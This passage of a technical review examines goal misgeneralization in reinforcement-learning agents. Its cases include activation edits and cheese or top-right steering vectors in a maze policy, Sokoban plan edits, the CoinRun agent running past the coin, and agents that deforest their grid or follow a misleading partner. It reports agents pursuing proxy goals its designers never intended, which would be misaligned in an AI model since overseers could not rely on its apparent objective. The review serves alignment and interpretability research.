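The score is the geometric mean of the action probabilities along the route, so a route does not score lower just for being long. For example, two steps with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a score of 0.6. On 13 by 13 mazes, the average score over all open squares was 0.647 with the edit to channel 55 and 0.695 when the researchers edited one activation in each of the 11 channels.

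A route can score high even if the mouse almost never takes it, so these scores are not success rates. Suppose a route has 19 corridor steps, each with a probability of 0.9, and one fork where the mouse takes the correct branch only 1 percent of the time. The score is 0.72, higher than either average. Experimenters who use this measure should also report how often the agent arrives and the probability of the correct turn at each fork.

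Putting real cheese on the target square worked better than either edit. Mini and colleagues infer that the network also registers the cheese outside the channels they found. Both methods depend on the network's response to cheese, so the result with real cheese is a useful upper limit on what an edit can do.

Targets far from the route to the top-right corner were harder to reach. In the comments on the original post, one of the researchers (Mini et al.) guessed, without measuring, that edits to about 11 activations would succeed about 50 percent of the time for targets in the top left and 14 percent for those in the bottom right. The edits raised the probability of reaching squares at every distance from the usual route, but the distant squares started from a lower probability. A policy with a strong habit of going to the top right and a weaker response to cheese would show the same pattern.

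### What the cheese edits moved

All of the edits so far moved the network's record of the cheese, which was the intended goal. They show that the network's response to the cheese depends on a position that an experimenter can change, but not that the network has a similar record for the corner, the proxy goal.

The difference matters most for the network that Langosco and colleagues trained with the cheese always in the corner. Turner, who supervised the maze project, reports that this network never goes out of its way for cheese, so it has no response to cheese that an edit could retarget. It is the clearest case of goal misgeneralization in the set, but the cheese edits don't show whether it pursues a location.

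### The cheese vector and the top-right vector

Mini and colleagues also changed all the activations of one layer at once. To make a "cheese vector", they placed the mouse at its starting square, ran the network on the same maze with and without cheese, and subtracted the second set of activations from the first. They then subtracted this vector from the activations at every later position of the mouse. In 100 mazes, this made the mouse much less likely to turn toward the cheese at the decision square.

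The subtraction seems to hide the cheese. In some mazes, the mouse behaved just as it did with no cheese, though in a few it behaved differently. The vector also worked in another maze if the cheese there was within about two squares of its original position. Random numbers of similar size did not have this effect, but Mini and colleagues report that these numbers made the policy somewhat incoherent.

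Adding the cheese vector did not make the mouse seek cheese more. Mini and colleagues suggest that the network already detects visible cheese well enough that a stronger signal has no effect.

Turner then made a "top-right vector" by taking the activations for a maze with an extra corridor leading to the extreme top-right square and subtracting those for the same maze without the corridor. Adding this vector made the mouse more likely to go to the corner, including in some mazes where it normally stopped at a dead end nearby. Adding it while subtracting the cheese vector produced both effects.

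Subtracting the top-right vector, however, did almost nothing. If the mouse went to the corner because the vector recorded its location, subtracting the vector should have weakened the mouse's tendency to go there. Turner had no explanation. One possibility is that the vector signals an open route to the extreme corner. Most mazes have no such route, so there would usually be no signal to remove. Adding the vector would then strengthen the tendency to go to the corner, even though the vector doesn't usually cause it.

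Transfers between mazes give mixed evidence on whether the vector encodes a place or a direction. In one maze, a vector from another maze seemed to push the mouse up and then right, which suggests a direction. In another, a vector from a small maze drew the mouse to the middle of a larger one. This could mean the vector encodes a place. The picture of a small maze has padding around it, so if the maze sits in the middle of the picture, its top-right corner is near the middle too, and the vector may have encoded that position. Each result comes from a single maze, so neither settles the question.

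To show that the network contains a movable record of the corner, an experimenter would need an edit that sends the mouse to a different place as if that place were the corner. For example, the edit might draw the mouse to the top left from several starting squares, with no cheese in the maze and without using the cheese channels. An edit that only makes the mouse more likely to go where it already tended to go would be a much weaker result.

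### Several goals or several habits

Mini and colleagues conclude that the network pursues several goals and that which one it pursues depends on the context. They argue that if features of the maze predict the mouse's choice, that choice depends on context and is not random. That is true, but a mixture of habits that switches by context would make the choice just as predictable. The regression shows that something in the maze triggers one behavior or the other, but it cannot show whether that behavior then adjusts to reach a place.

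The edits are better evidence on that point. If changing one number brings the mouse through several forks to a chosen region, in mazes with different walls, the network must be combining the edited position with the layout. "Pursued location" is therefore the better description for cheese in the upper part of the maze, even though the pursuit is unreliable.

It is still hard to tell whether the network pursues the top-right corner or moves toward it out of habit. Trim and Grayston (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, studied a maze network from the same project and tested it in a maze where the mouse could go up or take a left turn that brought it closer to the corner. The network gave the left turn a probability of 96 percent. This rules out a simple preference for moving up, but it is one decision in one maze, and a rule that responds to the shape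 of nearby passages could also produce it.

Trim and Grayston also placed the mouse in the top-right corner and the cheese at the bottom left. Moving down was the most probable action, at about 51 percent. Moving left, the first step on the route to the cheese, had a probability of less than 10 percent. So the mouse tended to leave the corner without heading for the cheese. This is only slight evidence against the idea that the mouse was pursuing the corner, since training episodes ended at the cheese.

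The network's last convolutional layer provides some support for the habit interpretation. A 2023 forum post, *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, examined this layer in the network that Mini and colleagues had studied and found that high values in channel 121 meant, in effect, "go up". When the values were high and the cheese was in the training region, going up almost always led to it. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse still went up in 95 percent of 1,000 mazes with high values, and usually missed the cheese. In mazes with the cheese at the bottom right, changing the channel's values increased the share in which the mouse found the cheese from 40 to 52 percent of 1,000 mazes.

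The post proposes that many such channels push for particular actions and that the network adds up the pushes. However, any network that outputs moves, including one that pursues a location, must turn its information into directions at some point, so we need to know what sets the channels. According to *localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy*, they often indicate the path to the top right when the cheese is outside the training region. This path winds differently in each maze, so the channels respond to the layout, but the post leaves open how they come to favor that path.

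Mini and colleagues had expected to find a cheese goal and a corner goal, and at first treated runs that ended elsewhere as exceptions. They later decided that the network's goals were richer than those two. They may be right, but an account that adds a goal for each unexpected destination can fit any behavior. It becomes testable if the researchers name the extra destination in advance and check whether the mouse reaches it from several directions.

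A reader of the original post objected that channel 55 might hold only the network's belief about where the cheese is, not a motive to go there. A member of Mini's team replied that a motive is the whole circuit that draws the mouse to a place, and the record of the place is one part of it. The dispute matters little for telling a pursued location from a habit, because pursuing a location requires a position that sets the policy's actions, whether that position is called a belief or a motive.

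Another reader pointed out that erasing the cheese from the input picture could produce the same effect as the cheese vector, and expected the same trick to work in later layers as long as the network was still mainly decoding the picture. An edit to an early layer may therefore add little to a test that moves the real object. Edits are more informative in later layers, or when no object marks the target, as with the corner.

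### Editing plans in Sokoban

Later work edited a different kind of record, an agent's plan for solving Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked target squares. The player can't pull boxes, so one wrong push can make the puzzle impossible. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Bush, Chung and colleagues studied an agent whose network updates a grid-shaped memory several times before each move. They trained probes to read, for each square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together these readings form a plan, and they usually traced connected routes from boxes to targets.

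The researchers then built levels with a short route, which the agent normally took, and a long one. They edited the agent's memory so that the squares on the short route read "never" and the start of the long route read as the next step. An edit counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. In the third layer, edits to the agent's own route succeeded in 98.8 percent of trials and edits to a box's route in 80.6 percent. Edits of similar size from untrained probes succeeded in 27.8 and 4.1 percent, respectively.

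The agent still had to solve the level by getting the boxes onto the targets, so the edit changed its route but not its destination. This makes the edit an internal counterpart of the detour test. The gridworld experiment in *Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) is similar, since its policy learns to reach one goal and acquires a preference between two routes only after training. Success in such experiments shows that an experimenter can steer the route, but not that they can retarget the policy.

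Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) came closer to a retargeting test in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*. On difficult levels, they edited several kinds of record, including the record of which target the agent would fill next. The table gives each probe's F1 score, which measures how accurately it read the record, and how often an edit changed the agent's behavior as intended. The best-case column counts a success if any of the alternatives worked.

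| Record | F1 score of the probe | Average success of edits | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of a box's next push | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent's next step | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Edits to the next target had little effect. The agent solves puzzles by putting boxes on targets, so this result doesn't show that it has none. The probe read the next target poorly, so the edit may have missed the place where the network records it. Or the network may have no single record of the next target and work on all the targets at once. A failed edit is weak evidence that the agent isn't pursuing a location until the experimenter has shown that the edit changes the right record.

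When Taufeeque and colleagues forced the agent onto a poor plan and then stopped editing, it usually formed a better plan and followed it. This resembles how an agent heads for its target again after being displaced. But they edited the memory only at the square that the box or agent occupied, so the rest of the memory still held conflicting information. The agent may have gone back to what was left of its old plan.

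In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) traced where the plans come from and found channels that directly store future moves. Segments of a route grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, one square at a time, and negative values at walls stop them. Erasing the stored values of the 59 channels that hold routes lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6 percent, while erasing those of the other 37 lowered it by 10.5 percent. Four networks trained from other random starting weights were organized similarly.

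In this network the target squares help generate the route, as a location must if the agent is pursuing it. Eight channels hold the positions of objects, mostly targets. The closest match to the cheese experiment would be to mark an empty square as a target in those channels and see whether the network extends a route backward from it and whether the agent pushes a box there. Even that would retarget the intended goal, because Sokoban rewards the agent for filling the targets.

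This work also suggests one reason an edit might fail for distant targets. The network had trained only on 10 by 10 boards. When Taufeeque and colleagues multiplied the weights that extend routes by 1.4, longer routes became stable and the agent solved a 40 by 40 level. Before that change, an experimenter could have mistaken a route that faded out for a missing goal. The same change would be worth trying in other networks where edits work for nearby targets but fail for distant ones.

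### Combining an edit with a blocked route

*Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) reports an edit that changed both the destination and the route. Its agents receive a goal as part of their input and learn an internal description of each state. They headed for the nearest region whose description resembled the goal's, even when a shorter path led straight to the goal. When the researchers changed a region's description to make the agents avoid it, the agents found other paths to the goal. But the change was in place during both training and testing, so the agents could have learned the new routes, and the result doesn't show how a frozen policy would respond to the same edit.

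For a frozen maze policy, the experimenter could combine an activation edit with the paired mazes described earlier, which block different branches of the same fork. Neither maze would contain cheese, and the edit would mark the same square in both. If the network combines the edited position with the wall layout, the mouse should take the open branch each time. If the edit only biases movement in one direction, the mouse should turn the same way in both mazes.

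## Does the CoinRun agent seek the end of the level or just move right?

CoinRun is the best-known case of goal misgeneralization, and several groups have confirmed its central finding: an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end doesn't pursue the coin when it is somewhere else. It is less clear what the agent does pursue, if anything. One experiment gives good evidence that it isn't trying to stay at the wall where the level ends. But the published tests don't distinguish a habit of moving right from the goal of getting as far right as possible. An agent with that goal would turn back when the way ahead is closed.

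### What the agent can see

Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) trained the CoinRun agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. They described it in *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, an early version of the paper that Langosco and colleagues published in 2022. Cobbe and colleagues report that episodes in their own CoinRun experiments averaged about 100 steps. At that length, the agent's training would amount to about 2 million episodes, or about 20 attempts at each level.

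The feedforward network has no memory, and the single image it receives at each step shows only part of the level. The game scrolls to keep the character in the center of the image, as Jacob Hilton and colleagues explain in *Understanding RL Vision*, a 2020 study of a similar CoinRun agent. The end of the level comes into view only when the character gets near it.

For most of a CoinRun level, the network has no information about how far away the end is, or even which side it is on, so it can only move right by default, as it learned to do in training. An agent that seeks the end must therefore move right until the end comes into view and then head for it. It can behave differently from an agent that just moves right only when the end is visible or when something blocks the way right.

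### Coins collected by accident

In the random-coin test, the experimenters put the coin at a random accessible place in each new level. An agent that runs right will hit some coins by accident, so the number it collects means little without a baseline.

Langosco and colleagues used a baseline with an invisible coin to estimate how often a policy that can't see the coin would miss it. Their agent missed the coin less often than that, so it may have had a slight tendency to go to the coin, even though it usually ran past it.

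Shah and colleagues got a different result when they repeated the experiment with 10 agents of a different design that included memory. Over 1,000 episodes each, these agents earned nearly the same reward whether or not the coin was visible. Shah and colleagues concluded that the agents hit the coin only by chance. The two groups used different networks and training methods, and either could explain the difference.

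Making an object invisible can reveal whether an agent depends strongly on seeing it. In *Understanding RL Vision*, the agent hit deadly buzzsaws in 0.37 percent of levels when they were visible and in 32.2 percent when the researchers made them invisible. Hiding the coin had little or no effect, which is therefore good evidence that the coin has little influence on these agents.

In the paper *CoinRun*, a third group (Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues, 2023) compared its agent with a fixed movement rule. The group trained the agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. The agent got the coin in 59.13 percent of the test levels. A rule that randomly alternated between moving right, jumping right, and moving down and right got it in 55.50 percent.

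With so many levels, the gap of 3.63 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, since it is more than 11 times its standard error if the runs are independent. But the gap may not come from the agent pursuing the coin. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that the trained agent avoids monsters and lava better and gets stuck less often, so it passes more of the places where a coin might be. The invisible-coin baseline is a better test of whether the agent pursues the coin because it can keep the agent's other skills the same.

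The comparison is still useful because a rule that never moves left collected almost as many coins as the trained network. Running the same rule on ordinary training levels would also be useful. If a rule that handled obstacles better could complete nearly all of them without moving left, training would have put little pressure on the network to learn more than a habit of moving right.

Armstrong and colleagues also show a level in which the agent jumps against the right-hand wall forever while the coin is visible behind the agent. This is weaker evidence of indifference to the coin than it looks. Coins never appear in the left half of the image in ordinary levels, so the network had no practice in responding to one there. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) show their own agent jumping over a coin ahead of it. This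 is better evidence because the network has seen coins in that part of the image.

### A few random coins in training

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place 0, 2, 3, 6 or 11 percent of the time. In a comment on jbkjr and Langosco's account, adamShimi read the results as showing that at 2 percent, the agent ran past the coin to the end about a third as often as with no random coins, but noticed that agents also died or got stuck more often. Before it had the skill to do anything else, the network may have learned from the random coins that running right isn't always enough.

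Shah and colleagues varied the range of coin positions instead. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20 percent of the level learned to collect it wherever it appeared in new levels.

Both changes produce new policies, so neither shows what the original agent was doing.

### Through the end wall

Langosco and colleagues then changed the game so that the character could pass through the end wall, and ran the trained agent on it without further training. They reasoned that if the agent was heading for the wall, it should stay there or come back after passing through. The agent reached the wall in 114 episodes, and in all of them it went through and kept moving right.

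We can calculate how low the true rate might be. If the agent passes through with probability p each time, the probability of 114 passes in 114 attempts is p¹¹⁴. The 95 percent one-sided lower bound is the value of p that makes this equal to 0.05:

p = 0.05^(1/114) ≈ 0.974.

With 95 percent confidence, the agent passes through at least 97.4 percent of the time when it reaches such a wall. This bound holds if the episodes are independent and come from the same level generator. It excludes episodes in which the agent died or got stuck before reaching the wall.

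The experiment describes only one trained agent, so the bound applies only to that agent. Another network with different starting weights might turn back. Counting networks rather than episodes gives one success in one attempt, and the same calculation then gives a lower bound of only 5 percent for the share of networks that behave this way. Repeating the test on 10 networks would provide much more evidence about that share than running another 1,000 episodes with the first.

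After the agent passed through the wall, it kept moving right, away from the wall. This rules out "go to the wall" as a description of the agent if the wall is meant as a location it pursues. "Move right" and "get as far right as possible" both predict this behavior, so both remain possible.

The wall could still play a weaker role. The agent couldn't pass through the end wall in training, so the network saw only its left-facing side. The agent might approach a tall, left-facing wall when one is ahead and otherwise move right. An experimenter could test this with a fork that has both branches in view, one leading to a tall wall and the other continuing to the right. An agent that approaches such walls should favor the branch with the wall, even after the experimenter swaps the upper and lower branches.

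### Why the critic gives a different answer

The network has two outputs. The actor gives a probability for each possible next action, and the critic estimates how much future reward to expect, with a discount for delay. During training, the critic's estimates help determine which actions become more likely. But as jbkjr and Langosco point out, the agent doesn't use these estimates to choose its actions. The critic can therefore give a high value to a place that the actor leaves.

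Langosco and colleagues averaged the critic's value estimates over 950 images from different stages of levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and the coin made no significant difference at any stage. In a typical episode with the permeable wall, the estimate peaked around step 35, when the agent was just left of the wall, and the agent then kept walking.

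The behavioral test indicates that the agent was not heading for the wall, even though the critic valued that state most. A researcher who inferred the agent's goal from the critic's values would therefore have been wrong. Langosco and colleagues describe what the actor learned as a "non-robust proxy of a non-robust proxy". The critic learned to value the wall as a proxy for the coin, and the actor learned to move right as a proxy for reaching the wall.

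In training, the reward always came just before the wall, so the critic's high estimate there was correct. The area beyond the wall never appeared in training, so the critic's lower estimate for that area may reflect an unfamiliar image as much as a preference for the wall.

Ordinary levels are also a risky basis for inferring which object the critic values. *Understanding RL Vision* uses attribution, a method that divides the critic's estimate among the objects in the image, and in its examples the coin often contributes positively. But coins and long walls always appear together at the end of a level. If the estimate should rise by 2 percentage points when the end comes into view, the network could add 1 point for the coin and 1 for the wall, or 3 for the coin and −1 for the wall. Only a level that separates the two objects can show how much each one contributes.

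jbkjr and Langosco applied the same method to levels with the coin in random places, and the coin generally no longer contributed to a higher estimate. They also ran the published network from *Understanding RL Vision* in these levels, and it too ignored the coin and went right to the end. Hilton cautioned in a comment that the network had trained on a slightly different version of the game, so the test levels were less familiar than the experimenters had realized. The run is still a useful replication, because the network kept its skill in the other version.

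### "The end of the level" in later accounts

The researchers who ran the permeable-wall test concluded that the actor has a "move right" objective, but their papers also describe its goal as the right-hand end of the level. That wording is common in later work. Of six later papers that describe the agent, three name the end of the level: Shah and colleagues, *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) and *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. Trinh and colleagues and *Institutional AI* describe a direction. Armstrong and colleagues do both, defining a reward for getting to the right of the level but labelling it "go to the right".

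Rohin Shah has also described the agent both ways. In a comment on the account by jbkjr and Langosco, Shah wrote that the agent learns to move to the right, but a 2022 paper by Shah and colleagues describes its goal as reaching the end of the level.

Hilton's comment that the agent is "best described as trying to get to the end of the level" contrasts the end with the coin, and the evidence supports that contrast. The wording does little harm when the question is whether the agent pursues the coin, but it can mislead readers who take it as evidence that the agent has a destination and would find another route to it.

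*The Reasons that Agents Act* proposes a formal test of whether an agent intended an outcome, and applies it by placing the coin directly in front of the agent. An agent that trained with coins in many places no longer travels to the end of the level, so it intended to get the coin. The standard agent still goes to the end, so getting the coin wasn't what it intended. By the same reasoning, an agent that intended to reach the wall should stop moving to the right once it gets there, but the agent in the permeable-wall test kept going.

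### What later studies add

Trinh and colleagues studied whether an agent could avoid mistakes by asking for help. They trained an agent on ordinary CoinRun levels and ran it on 1,000 levels with the coin in random places. In one version, the agent handed control to an expert whenever the probability of its most likely action fell below a set threshold. It asked for help most often at the far right wall and rarely at the coin.

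Trinh and colleagues suggest that the agent may notice at the wall that the coin is missing. A simpler explanation is that successful training episodes ended at the coin, so the network had little practice choosing actions at the wall. Either way, the actor's action probabilities change at the wall, which is evidence against the simplest habit explanation, that the network gives moving right the same probability everywhere. The change doesn't show that the agent's goal is to reach the wall.

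They also trained two helper networks to control when the expert takes over. The first received the game image and handed control to the expert 11.4 percent of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The second received only the agent's internal features from the layer just before its output. It did so 6.1 percent of the time with the coin present and 13.4 percent with it absent, mostly near ledges.

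The evidence supports the claim that the agent's last internal layer contains little usable information about the coin. Trinh and colleagues go further and conclude that the agent's internal state doesn't represent the coin at all. But a network can detect an object in an early layer and discard the information later, and *Understanding RL Vision* found a feature that responds to coins in the third of its agent's five convolutional layers. The same comparison would be informative for the end wall if the wall's position varied between levels.

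*Understanding RL Vision* also offers a way to test the wall's influence. The researchers edited the network's weights to remove the feature that detects buzzsaws. Collisions with buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 percent of levels, with no measurable effect on other skills. The same network has a feature for long, left-facing walls, and removing it would show whether the agent then behaves differently near the end of the level. If the agent's behavior didn't change, that would be only weak evidence that the wall has no influence. The buzzsaw edit had less than half the effect of making the buzzsaws invisible, so the network evidently had other ways to detect them, and the same could be true of walls.

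More recent work has mostly turned to other questions. *YRC-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for deciding when an agent should hand control to an expert, includes CoinRun levels of varying difficulty, but harder levels don't distinguish seeking the end of the level from just moving right. Brown and Young study how goals generalize in mazes with two objects, where an agent can show a preference by choosing one of them.

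### Tests that would separate the explanations

Four tests would bear directly on the question, but none of these studies reports any of them. The table shows what the agent would do in each test under three explanations, assuming it has the skill the test requires. "Seeks the end" means the agent heads for the end of the level when the end is visible and otherwise moves right.

| Test | Moves right | Gets as far right as possible | Seeks the end |
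|---|---|---|---|
| Start at the right-hand end | Pushes or jumps against the wall | Stays at the wall | Stays at the wall |
| Mirrored level, with the end in view on the left | Goes right, away from the end | Goes right, away from the end | Turns left |
| Passage that requires a long move left | Gets stuck at the barrier | Goes left, then around | Goes left if the end is in view beyond the barrier |
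| Open level with no end | Runs right until time runs out | Runs right until time runs out | Runs right until time runs out |

Starting the agent at the right-hand end is a useful control, although it doesn't separate these three explanations. It shows how often the agent drifts left by chance when it can't go any farther right. If the agent regularly ran all the way to the left, that would count against all three explanations and suggest that it was heading for whichever end was farther away.

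The open level is also more useful for other candidates. An agent with memory, like those Shah and colleagues trained, could have learned to run for about the usual length of a level and then stop. The agent without memory can't count its steps, so it should keep running.

In a mirrored level, the end has to be visible from the starting point. Otherwise, an agent that seeks the end can't tell that the end is on the left, and will go right just like an agent that has only learned to move right. If the end is visible, going left would be strong evidence that the agent is responding to it, because training never rewarded the agent for going left to reach the end. Going right would be weaker evidence against this, because the network has never seen the end of a level on the left side of the image and may not recognize it there.

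Only the passage that requires moving left can distinguish a habit of moving right from an attempt to get as far right as possible. Suppose the character is in a low tunnel that is closed on the right. Several squares to the left, a hole in the roof opens onto a path that leads back over the tunnel to the right. A policy that just moves right and jumps will stay at the closed end, while one that tries to get as far right as possible will go left to the hole, climb out and run over the top.

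The whole detour has to fit on the screen. If the closed end goes out of view as the agent backs away, an agent without memory can no longer tell that the tunnel is blocked, so it may turn around and go back in even if it was trying to get as far right as possible. The experimenter can start with a hole one square to the left and move it farther away in steps, as long as the agent can still see both the hole and the closed end.

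The agent could also fail in the tunnel because it lacks practice moving left. *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation* (2018), which trained networks to imitate expert play in CoinRun, suggests that the experts used the "left" action less often than other actions. The experimenter should check recordings of ordinary levels for places where the agent steps back, for example to avoid a monster. If it never does, getting stuck in the tunnel may be a capability failure.

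Armstrong and colleagues used a proprietary method to produce two possible reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for going right. A person chose the first, and the agent trained on it for another 100,000 steps. In the level where the standard agent kept jumping at the wall, the retrained agent turned back and took the coin. This shows that a network can learn the necessary movements, but not that the standard agent could have made them.

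Cobbe and colleagues built a variant, CoinRun-Platforms, that could provide the missing practice in moving left. Its coins are scattered over a larger level, and the agent sometimes has to retrace its steps to collect them. An experimenter could train a new agent on a mixture of these levels and ordinary ones, then test it in the tunnel with no coins in view. Getting stuck would then be better evidence of a habit, because the agent would have practiced moving left. But this agent would again be a new policy, and its training would have rewarded it for turning back.

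## What the maze and gridworld studies tested

Unlike the CoinRun agent, most agents in mazes and gridworlds see the whole map at every step, which makes it easier to test whether they head for a distant place. The published studies mostly tested which of two things an agent pursues, such as the cheese or the corner. They give good evidence on that question, but much less on whether the agent adjusts its route to reach one place.

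### The corner maze

Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse in 100,000 random mazes with the cheese in the top-right corner. In new mazes with the cheese elsewhere, the mouse still went to that corner. They saw this in several training runs but don't report how often the mouse got there.

Success in the new mazes is evidence of transfer because the route to the corner is different in each one. The mazes have no loops, so a wrong turn leads to a dead end. Two junctions can have the same nearby walls but require opposite turns because of walls far away. The network also has no memory, so if it backs out of a dead end, it receives the same picture as before and tends to choose the same move again. To reach the corner reliably, it has to pick the right branch from the picture of the whole maze.

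The mouse's indifference to the cheese also counts against wall following, because a wall follower in a 13 by 13 maze would find the cheese within 192 steps wherever it was, and episodes last up to 500 steps.

The new mazes change the walls but not where the top-right corner lies relative to where the mouse starts. The mouse starts every episode in the bottom-left corner, so "the top-right corner" and "the corner farthest from the start" are the same place. Starting the mouse in the top-left corner would separate the two descriptions, because the farthest corner would then be the bottom-right one. The fixed start also leaves displacement untested. A top-left start would show whether the mouse can find its way through parts of the maze it rarely visited in training.

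In another series of runs, Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region at the top right, and widened the region from 1 to 16 squares. With a wider region, the corner is usually empty, so going there is no longer enough to earn the reward. The agents did better in fully random mazes as the region grew, but they kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. A mixed policy of going toward the top right, then approaching the cheese once it is near, would explain this. Each width required a new network, so the series doesn't show what the original mouse was doing.

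The widths are also hard to compare because the mazes vary in size. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramanauskas and Şimşek, 2023) describes a version of the game with mazes from 3 by 3 to 25 by 25 squares. If the region runs used the same range, with every odd size equally common, a region 16 squares wide covered the whole maze in 7 of the 12 sizes. The agents with the widest regions may have done well partly because the cheese could already be anywhere in many of their training mazes.

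### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a randomly placed yellow line, then tested it in mazes with a yellow gem and a red line, also placed at random, so no position was favored. The agent chose the gem in 89 percent of 102 trials (95 percent confidence interval about 82 to 94 percent), excluding mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem. It occasionally got stuck in a corner, which is a capability failure.

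Both objects are equally likely to be anywhere, so an agent that ignored them, for example by following walls, would reach each one first about half the time. To produce this preference, the agent's route must depend on where the gem is. A rule of stepping closer to the gem whenever possible would often fail, because many routes in a loop-free maze begin by leading away from the target. Pursuit of a visible object is the best explanation, although nobody tested it by blocking a route or by moving the gem while keeping the walls fixed.

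It is less clear which feature of the gem attracted the agent. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found that shrinking the picture from 512 by 512 to 64 by 64 pixels made the lines invisible to the agent about half the time, and the gems only about 20 percent of the time. If an agent had no preference, went to whichever object it could see, and chose at random when it saw both or neither, it would take the gem in 50 + (80 − 50)/2 = 65 percent of trials. Visibility could therefore explain part of the 89 percent but not all of it. The missing lines also affected training, because in mazes where the agent couldn't see its target, training rewarded any search pattern that found it.

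Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed these differences by building a 5 by 5 maze without dead ends and redrawing both objects in pure colors. They trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels, and tested each on 1,000 new levels. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference and still navigated well. Many agents preferred the line when it was green instead of red.

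The agents receive a picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is bright in both red and green. An agent that learned to find the yellow line through the green channel would later go to a green line, while one that used the red channel would go to the yellow gem instead. On black backgrounds, agents split about evenly between a red line and a green one, and this choice explained 56 percent of the variation in how strongly they preferred the yellow gem to the red line. The description "pursues yellow things" is therefore too simple. For many agents, "pursues whatever is bright in the green channel" may be more accurate, and the random seed helps determine which channel an agent relies on.

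The same study provides a baseline for choice tests. When one of the two objects was invisible, agents heading for a yellow line stepped on the invisible object first about 20 percent of the time. Choosing an object 80 percent of the time in that small maze therefore indicates a full preference for it.

### Keys, chests and the inventory display

In the third environment from Langosco and colleagues, the agent collected keys in a maze and used one to open each chest. It was rewarded only for opening chests. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, and test mazes had twice as many keys as chests. The agent made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although it needed only half of them.

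Langosco and colleagues describe the learned goal as collecting as many keys as possible and sometimes visiting chests. A priority rule, "go to a key if there is one, otherwise to a chest", predicts nearly the same behavior. Both descriptions require the agent to find its way to objects in varied places, so the result is evidence against a habit of moving in a fixed direction. But it doesn't distinguish wanting keys from being attracted to pictures of keys.

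The keys-and-chests game shows the keys the agent has collected as icons in the top-right corner of the screen. The agent occasionally spent the rest of an episode trying to reach these icons instead of opening the remaining chests. In training, keys were scarce and chests plentiful, so the agent could usually use a key soon after finding it and had little practice with a full display. The episodes suggest that a key's appearance and screen position influence the agent's movements even when there is no key to collect.

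An experimenter could turn this accident into a retargeting test by moving the display to another corner. If the agent follows the icons, they are the cause of its movement. If it still goes to the top right, it may have some other tendency to go there. The experimenter could also hide the display but leave the agent its keys, to see how it behaves without the distraction.

### Monsters, trees and a misleading partner

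Shah and colleagues studied an agent in an open 14 by 14 grid with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple and loses 1 when a monster attacks, unless it has a shield, in which case the attack destroys both the shield and the monster. They trained agents on 25-step episodes and tested them on 200-step episodes. In the longer episodes, the agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but they kept collecting shields and got fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes. Agents trained on 100-step episodes didn't have this problem, and once the monsters were gone, they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

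A habit of approaching nearby shields and apples and avoiding monsters predicts the same behavior as a goal of owning shields. Because the grid has no walls, an agent that steps toward a visible shield will usually make the same moves as one that plans a route to it.

The longer episodes also changed two things at once, because the monsters disappeared and the agent passed the 25th step for the first time. If the network has a memory, as the CoinRun agents of Shah and colleagues did, either change could affect its behavior. Starting some episodes with no monsters would separate the two effects. If the agent collects shields from the first step of such an episode, the number of steps elapsed can't be the reason.

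The tree-harvesting agent never stops learning, so its environment has no separate test phase. It earns a point for each tree it chops in a 10 by 10 grid that holds up to 10 trees. New trees appear more often when more are standing. In Shah and colleagues' settings, the chance of a new tree at each step is about 29 percent with nine trees, 9 percent with one, and one in a million with none. As the agent became good at chopping, it cleared most of its grids and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to leave trees standing.

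"Walk to the nearest tree and chop it" predicts the deforestation completely. Until the agent was skilled enough to run out of trees, that rule had always paid. To measure how eagerly the agent harvested with a given number of trees, Shah and colleagues compared its score with a random policy's and a greedy policy's:

affinity = (agent's score − random score) / (greedy score − random score).

By the end, the affinity was near 0 with one to six trees and rose sharply at seven. A policy that harvests sustainably would show this pattern, but so would a fixed rule to chop only when there are at least seven trees. Either way, the agent learned this restraint through further training, so the result shows relearning rather than how a frozen policy responds. The experiment tests how fast the agent harvests, not whether it seeks a particular place.

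The agent in the three-dimensional world had to visit five colored spheres in the right order, which changed every episode. In training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present and could disappear partway through. The agent learned to follow the partner, remember the order and continue alone. For the test, Shah and colleagues replaced the partner with one that always went to a wrong sphere next and never disappeared. The agent followed this partner anyway and scored far worse than a random policy.

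"Follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the order the partner shows" both predict everything the agent did in this test, because the partner never left. Removing the misleading partner halfway through, as the training suggests, would easily separate the two rules. An agent that had learned the order would keep visiting the wrong spheres, while one that only follows would have no guide. Having the partner lead the agent to empty floor would test whether the spheres affect its behavior at all.

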